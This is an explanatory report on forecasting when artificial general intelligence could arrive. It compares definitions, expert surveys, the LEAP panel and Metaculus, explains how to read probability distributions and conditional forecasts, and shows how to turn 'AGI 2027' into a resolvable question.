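# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence could arrive, and whether today's AI deployment is on a path to it

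## What AGI timelines are and where AI stands in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone such as AGI. Timelines differ by decades. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI by 2030, while the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for a closely related milestone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years. They also found that forecasters often mean different events by "AGI", which accounts for part of the spread in timelines. The rest is real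 disagreement between people who have similar training and look at the same data but reach very different conclusions.

### How developers make and run current models

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer turns such a network into a product. In the first large step, pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

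Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, and post-training makes it useful. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a reward. People can supply the reward by rating answers. In mathematics and programming, software can supply it by checking whether an answer is correct or a program runs. These automatic rewards bear directly on timelines. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and many others regard the density of feedback as the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. Code gives feedback within seconds, while a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong, and the result may still be unclear.

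Developers can also improve a trained model's results by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Such "reasoning" models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which they split a problem into parts and compare possible answers. The extra computation adds to the cost of every answer, whereas developers pay for pretraining once. The gains have been largest in mathematics, software and science, where each step is comparatively easy to check.

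An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, plus software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, act, look at the result and try again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, uses the same screens, keyboard and mouse commands that a person would. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that this saves companies some of the work of building a special connection to every program.

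Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. Leading models scored above 80% on it in 2025, and OpenAI reports 96% for GPT-6 Astra. Several problems distort these scores. Questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to well-known tests, and, according to Sarma and colleagues, models often score close to the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of release.

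Scaffolding, the software around a model, can also change its score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. That was far above ordinary runs of other leading models, but OpenAI had run Astra inside its own scaffolding, and Franzen points out that the other models may have had a different set-up. The chipmaker NVIDIA had already reached 100% on the public part of the test in August 2026 with a purpose-built agent architecture. Such scores therefore measure a model together with its scaffolding. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that systems often do better on tests than in ordinary use.

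### Capability, deployment and changes in society

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters tend to run together.

- **Capability existence** is the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Outsiders may not know, and even the developer may find it hard to prove with tests.
- **Operational deployment** comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Law, regulation or the developer's own strategy can hold it back.
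- **The onset of societal transformation** comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

Their example is a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Suppose that in 2030 a company has a system that can do almost any desk job as well as a professional. The researcher is then right. The company spends the next year on safety tests. Hospitals, banks and courts wait for liability rules, and other employers have to reorganise work built around human staff. Chips are scarce, so the system is at first too expensive for most uses. If employment figures hardly move until the mid-2040s, the economist is right too, because the two forecasts are about different events.

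The time between the stages also has to be forecast. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that very capable AI might help with its own deployment. However, the ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts people who tried a product, and a product can gain users quickly without soon raising output across an industry. The electricity figure concerns that output, which depends on how firms organise their work.

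Which stage matters depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has to watch for the capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. A ministry of education can follow the labour market and will have more time to adjust.

### How to read a forecast

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A fuller forecast gives, for each year *t*, the probability *F(t)* that the event has happened by the end of that year. *F* never falls, and it may never reach 100%, because the event may never happen. The 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are the years in which *F* reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The mode is the single most likely year, the one in which *F* rises most.

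The median and the mode are easy to confuse. The invented forecast below has a mode of 2029 and a median of 2032.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 9% | 14% |
| 2029 | 11% | 25% |
| 2030 | 10% | 35% |
| 2031 | 8% | 43% |
| 2032 | 7% | 50% |
| 2033–2060 | 40%, thinly spread | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

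The 10th percentile falls in 2028 and the 90th in 2060. The distribution has a long tail toward later years, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take many decades, and this tail makes the median later than the mode. A newspaper could truthfully report that this forecaster considers 2029 the most likely year for AGI, even though the forecaster gives that year only an 11% chance and gives a 75% chance that AGI will come later. Two people may also seem to disagree by three years when one has quoted the mode and the other the median of the same distribution.

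Percentiles can also run in either direction. In a table of dates like the one above, the 90th percentile is a late arrival. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, as writing in March 2026 that "we are now around the 90th percentile of my AI timelines from 2021". Christiano went on to warn of a possible fast takeoff "starting very soon", so he evidently meant that AI had advanced faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures that seemed possible in 2021.

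Many timelines are conditional on some assumption being true. Wiblin's view that full automation of AI research "feels plausible" in 2028 depends on current trends continuing for two more years. Sarma and colleagues likewise assume for most of their analysis that investment and technical improvement will continue, but they name several things that could stop this, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and regulation.

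To get from a conditional forecast to an overall one, a forecaster has to say how likely the condition is. If *A* is the arrival of AGI by a given year and *C* is the condition, then

P(*A*) = P(*A* if *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*A* if not *C*) × P(not *C*).

A forecaster might give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if investment keeps growing and a 25% chance if it stalls, and think continued growth is 70% likely. The overall probability would then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or just under 50%. Quoting the 60% without its condition would overstate the forecast by more than ten percentage points.

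Conditional forecasts are also more useful to people who have to act. Sarma and colleagues argue that an official can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The official could learn more by comparing two forecasts, one with the policy and one without it.

### The position in December 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. The strongest models open to the public include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released later that month. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a user's hardest projects. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then new, would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, as Sarma and colleagues note. Wiblin reported this July that agents often finish software tasks that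 would take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours, and by then METR had run out of standard tasks hard enough to measure them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release, the new Claude solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers accept every step.

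AI performance remains uneven. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing a task, despite its impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. In July, on a benchmark that imitates a month of office work with thousands of disordered files, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. But lists of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts still thought AI could not complete multi-day projects independently or do mathematics that requires new insight. By June, Anthropic was selling a model that, according to its *Claude Fable*, can work for days at a time, delegating parts of a project and checking its own work.

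People now openly dispute whether AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen reports that the company considers the model the likely start of AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports more cautiously that OpenAI does not officially call the model AGI and that Brockman was voicing a personal opinion. In both accounts, the claim is about what the model can do, so it could be true even if most workplaces have not yet changed.

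A forecaster therefore has to begin by defining the event, since probabilities for different events cannot be averaged together. The forecaster then collects forecasts from experts, crowds and companies and checks how accurate such forecasts have been. Extrapolating measured trends in capability gives a first projection, which the forecaster can adjust up or down using a model of computing power and automated AI research. The forecaster also has to judge whether current methods can reach AGI at all and how much today's adoption of AI reveals about that. Scenarios help to find possibilities that the trends leave out. The last step is to draw up a probability distribution and list the observations that would change it.

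## Defining the event to be forecast

A forecast of AGI can be scored only if people who disagree about AI could later agree on whether the event had happened. Few definitions of AGI meet this condition. The choice of definition also affects what people do with a forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 policy exercises in which participants recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

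### The definitions forecasters use

The 2047 date comes from a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which does not use the term AGI. It asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked about full automation of labour, which arrives when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither event requires employers to have adopted the machines. Read literally, both definitions are very demanding, because they include physical work and because a single task that people still do more cheaply would prevent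 HLMI. The survey could collect opinions without specifying a judge or a test, but without them two people who had bet on HLMI would have no agreed way to settle the bet.

Other surveys have used the same abbreviation for easier milestones. Sarma and colleagues quote a version in which machines "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks came from O*NET, an American database of occupations. This definition is far easier to check than "every task" because it specifies a list of tasks, a percentage and a comparison group.

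The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and skilled forecasters, has a stricter definition with a built-in way to resolve it. According to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged against how people performed in 2025.
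- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The 90% applies within each occupation, so a system that could do everything in law and accountancy but failed at a fifth of a translator's tasks would not qualify. The event occurs when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists, so panellists are predicting their own collective vote, which could come some time after the system does. A footnote in the published results describes the event differently, as a commercial system exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This wording compares the system with stronger human performers and omits the limit on cost.

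AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group that models AI progress, uses two other milestones. One, Automated Coder, is the point at which a company developing AGI "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers than stop using" AI for software engineering. This milestone is a preference, so a company can reach it without laying anyone off. An outsider could establish that preference only by asking managers, who may not know the answer or may have reasons to exaggerate. A company can also reach the milestone while human engineers still contribute a great deal, as long as AI contributes more.

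Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Sarma and colleagues trace it to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and say it includes the ability to adapt to new situations and learn new skills. When AI Futures gives a date for "AGI", it means TED-AI, a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile. The definition sets no limit on cost and does not require the system to be on sale. It also does not specify who the top experts are or how many failures "virtually all" permits.

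Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of many forecasters, has separate questions about a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. It has to resolve them using criteria that anyone can verify, so it relies on specific tests, some involving robotics. Sarma and colleagues consider these criteria easier to meet than many common definitions, and think the need for verifiable tests probably makes market forecasts earlier than survey forecasts. A system might pass all the tests and still be unable to do most jobs. But anyone could check whether it had passed, which nobody could do for TED-AI.

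OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to tasks, working hours or wages, and each reading gives a different year. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) approve of the charter's focus on what a system can do, but object that some tasks that call for intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no clear economic value. They also think the definition implies that a system must be deployed, because it produces economic value only when somebody uses it.

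Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Statisticians could measure that acceleration only after a delay, and they would still have to show that AI caused it.

### How much the wording matters

The 2023 survey provides a rare measure of how much wording can change a forecast. Its combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

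The order of these dates makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. If *H(t)* is the probability of HLMI by year *t* and *L(t)* is the probability of full automation by then, *L(t)* should be at least as high as *H(t)* in every year, but in the survey it was far lower.

Grace and colleagues put each question to a random subset of the survey's respondents, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation, so the gap does not show that individuals contradicted themselves. Random selection also makes it unlikely that one group was simply more sceptical about AI. The gap was not unique to 2023. In the first survey of the series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 50% point was about 45 years away for HLMI and 122 years away for full automation.

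Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the full-automation question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may have included physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks", and some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. That last mistake is easy to make, since even Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question ruled out.

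The forecasts of 2047 and 2116 are for nearly the same event, described in two different ways. The 69-year gap between them is larger than most disagreements between optimists and sceptics, so each date should be quoted with the question that produced it.

### Attempts to measure progress towards AGI

Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale, Levels of AGI. It rates a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well). An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people with the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English prose only with that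 of fluent, literate adults.

To count as "Competent AGI", a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple code. They place OpenAI's definition of AGI at the Exceptional level, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for the Competent level, two levels lower.

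The 2023 paper did not include a test. It suggested that the required share of tasks would be very high but probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too, but it gave no figure. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), describes how such a test might work. Testers would give an AI system unpublished tasks covering ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The 2026 paper illustrates the method with invented systems and reports large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

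*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores real models on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

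| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

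GPT-5 was the newest model they scored, and several generations have followed it. Later totals would need careful reading, because marks stop at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have added a point. The total can also hide an important gap. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it could not retain what it learned on the job. For the same reason, 57% does not mean that developers have done 57% of the work. Most of the gain since GPT-4 came from reading, mathematics, reasoning, vision and hearing, while the storage score did not change.

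Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not measure specialised professional skill or directly predict automation. A forecaster interested in jobs would do better with LEAP's definition. The score is more useful for identifying which abilities limit a system.

### Whether uneven abilities rule out a single threshold

Current models can do expert work on many hard problems and still fail at things most people find simple. Researchers call this jaggedness, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose publishing a profile of it for each model. Jaggedness is also the basis of an objection to forecasting AGI at all. If AI passes human level in mathematics in one year and in office administration ten years later, there is no moment when it becomes as capable as a person. Genewein and colleagues accept part of this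 objection and expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. The date of AGI would then be the date when the last ability reached human level, and many of the consequences would have come earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI may become dangerous in cybersecurity or biology before it meets any definition of AGI.

"All tasks" remains well defined however unevenly AI improves. For a fixed list of tasks, AGI in this sense arrives in the year AI reaches the required standard on the last one, assuming that later systems keep the abilities of earlier ones. As a hypothetical example, if AI masters ten tasks in 2023, 2024, 2025, 2025, 2026, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2031 and 2040, it can do more than half of them in 2026, 90% in 2031 and all of them in 2040. Uneven progress spreads these dates out but leaves each one precise, so a forecaster has to say which share of tasks is meant.

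The strict version also makes it easy to refute a claim that a system is an AGI, which is useful in a definition. Morris and colleagues observe that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. Burnell and colleagues likewise hold that a system does not match the generality of human intelligence if it lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties they list.

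But the reply works only for a fixed list, and nobody can list every task that people do. A single obscure task could also keep AI from doing "all" of them for years after it had changed most of the economy. The objection therefore applies to an unqualified "AGI", but not to a question that names its tasks and the share required. Another option is to grade generality itself. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define five levels by how many kinds of task a system has mastered. At the fourth, it can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. A review, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), notes that they were responding to the Levels of AGI scale, which has five levels of performance but sorts generality only into "narrow" and "general".

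### A checklist, applied to "AGI 2027"

In October 2026 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. A month earlier, OpenAI's president had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The prediction was already true, or nearly so, by that standard when it appeared, but it might still be false in 2030 by the standard of TED-AI. The table lists the questions the prediction leaves open and gives one possible set of answers.

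| Item to settle | How existing definitions differ | Choice for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "Every task" for HLMI; "most" work in OpenAI's charter; 90% within each occupation for LEAP | 90% of a random sample of 500 O*NET tasks |
| Comparison group | Well-educated adults, 90th-percentile professionals or top experts | The median person paid to do the task in 2025 |
| Reliability | Usually missing | Success in at least four of five attempts at each task |
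| Cost | Below human cost for HLMI; up to five times human cost for LEAP; no limit for TED-AI | Up to five times human cost |
| Physical work | Included in full automation of labour; excluded by LEAP | Excluded |
| Public or internal system | On sale for LEAP; inside a developer for Automated Coder | On sale to the public |
| Judge | A panel vote for LEAP; usually nobody | Professionals in each occupation, who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work |

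The prediction then becomes a question with a yes-or-no answer:

> On 31 December 2027, will the public be able to buy a single AI system that matches or beats the median 2025 professional on at least 450 of 500 non-physical tasks drawn at random from O*NET? The system must meet that standard in at least four of five attempts at each of those tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

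The definition needs a separate reliability requirement because small failure rates compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results when testers repeat a complex task, so one successful run is weak evidence that the system is reliable.

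The testers should draw the sample after the system goes on sale, so that its developer cannot train it on the chosen tasks. They should also record the human results before the end of 2027 and give people and machines the same instructions and tools. The last rule matters because, as Burnell and colleagues explain, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical memory, the test measures its ability to search. The software around the model counts as part of the system if buyers get it too. The question also needs a deadline for the testers' report and a rule that the question is void, rather than answered "no", if nobody runs the test.

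Some judgement is still needed, because O*NET describes tasks in a line or two and someone has to turn each description into an assignment that a person or a machine can complete. Short assignments would favour AI, because they leave out the months of accumulated context that many jobs depend on. The result also depends on which tasks are sampled. If a system can do exactly 90% of all the tasks, a sample of 500 will usually put the share between about 87% and 93%, so the question has to state that the sample result is final.

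Changing one line of the table produces a different question, and comparing the forecasts for the two questions can expose a mistake. Anyone who gives the question above a 30% chance must give at least 30% to a version that also counts systems a company hasn't released, and at most 30% to a version that uses the best professional as the standard instead of the median one.

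## Collecting forecasts from experts, crowds and AI companies

Nobody has asked a large group of experts the O*NET question above, so a forecaster has to start from answers to other questions. Each published estimate depends on who answered, when they answered, what event the question described and how an analyst combined the answers. The main sources are surveys of AI researchers, a standing panel of experts, an online forecasting site and statements by AI company leaders. Their central estimates range from 2028 to the late 2050s.

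### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2047 date for HLMI comes from the 2023 survey.

In *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, Grace explains how the team ran that wave. They wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, and paid those who replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. About 15% of those invited took part.

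Some respondents gave a probability for each year on a list, while others gave a year for each probability on a list. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The result depends on the type of average used. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, reports that switching from means to medians changes the combined forecast a great deal, while fitting a more flexible curve barely changes it. The reanalysis does not settle which average is better. Its firmest recommendation is to show the range of individual answers, which a single date hides. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that some respondents expected HLMI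 within a few years and others in hundreds of years.

The review contains a second example of inconsistent answers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s, but the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so AI being able to do that job should be at least as likely as HLMI. The gap may come partly from comparing an average with a median, and partly from respondents' lack of forecasting practice, since publishing papers on a type of algorithm does not teach anyone to forecast a whole field.

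Critics of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) have concentrated on the 85% who did not reply. One commenter argued that researchers who were unconcerned about AI may never have opened the survey. Grace replies that a 15% response rate is respectable for a mailing of this size, and that only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else, but this does not show that the timelines are unbiased. People with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the combined date earlier. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

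Changes between waves are better evidence than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical and any bias in the wording should affect each wave similarly. The HLMI date moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also widened the pool of respondents from two publication venues to six in 2023, which could account for some of the shift.

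AI Impacts' newest survey results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers answered in 2024, before developers had agents that could complete a day's programming. The 2047 forecast is even older and is now of historical interest. Grace recommends treating all of the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

### The LEAP panel

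LEAP sends the same group of people new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, recruits AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also recruits superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and members of the public for comparison.

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened. Forecasting Research reports that the median expert put the probability at 80%. If more than half do agree, the experts' median year for this was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

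The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast without the condition. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 removes the condition.

| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057, seven years after the headline date. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two separate questions, and the panellists most confident that AGI would arrive may also have expected it earliest.

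The LEAP experts' date of 2050 is slightly later than the 2047 of the AI Impacts survey, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet, since it excludes physical work and tolerates some failures. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, in a period of fast progress. They may be more cautious than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, or the difference may be another effect of wording.

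The same wave included a question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is for events like the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, compared with about a 22% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by then. Some of the difference may arise because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians. Experts may also think that AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

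Because many panellists stay on, LEAP can distinguish forecasters changing their minds from changes in who is on the panel. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the question about society nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. Asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

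The panel's medians hide a lot of disagreement. In LEAP's early results, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, the most confident quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30%. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026. The AGI forecasts date from six months before that proof and four months before GPT-6 Astra, so they are recent for an expert survey but already out of date.

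### The error in LEAP's scenario question

LEAP's most widely quoted early number came from a question about three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario, but the question hadn't asked for that probability. A footnote described a third question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

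Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, worked through the consequences. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, the panellist expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it does not, a share *b* will choose it anyway. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share:

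*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose *p* is 23%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, which are close to titotal's figures. The panellist's best answer is then about 36%, even though they see only a 23% chance of rapid progress. Conversely, if a panellist with the same expectations of the panel answers 23%, *p* is only about 4%. The share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the panellist expects everyone to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise.

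Few respondents probably did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later admitted misreading it. The answers behind the 23% are therefore probably a mix of probabilities and shares, and nobody can now tell which are which.

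The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert predicts "23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the results. The old version still appears elsewhere, such as in Wladawsky-Berger's December 2025 post, which gives "only a 23% chance".

Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about a vote because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives a result to score the forecasts against. Karger also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, but proposed asking panellists for their own probability as well as a forecast of the vote. That would require one extra question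 and would have prevented the confusion.

The correction does not address another of Bouchard's objections, that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no option to choose, and reading such an ambitious "slow" scenario may have pulled other answers upwards.

LEAP's AGI question avoids the main mistake because panellists estimate the probability of a majority vote rather than its size. Their answers still depend on their beliefs about both AI and the panel. For example, a panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2040.

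### Metaculus and other forecasting groups

Anyone can join Metaculus and revise a forecast at any time. Its main AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. In February 2026 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median had been 50 years away, but both of the February dates were two years later than they had been a year before.

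To satisfy the question, a single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes as human in a two-hour conversation with people who are trying to expose it.
- It scores highly on exam questions in a wide range of subjects.
- It solves programming problems of the kind that employers use in job interviews.
- It assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot.

80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because a system that could do every remote job would fail without the robotics, and too lax because none of the four tests requires a long project or an original scientific idea. The robotics condition may determine the forecast date, since Bouchard reported that Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, close to the 2033 median for AGI. If so, the 2033 date is a poor guide to when AI could do most office work.

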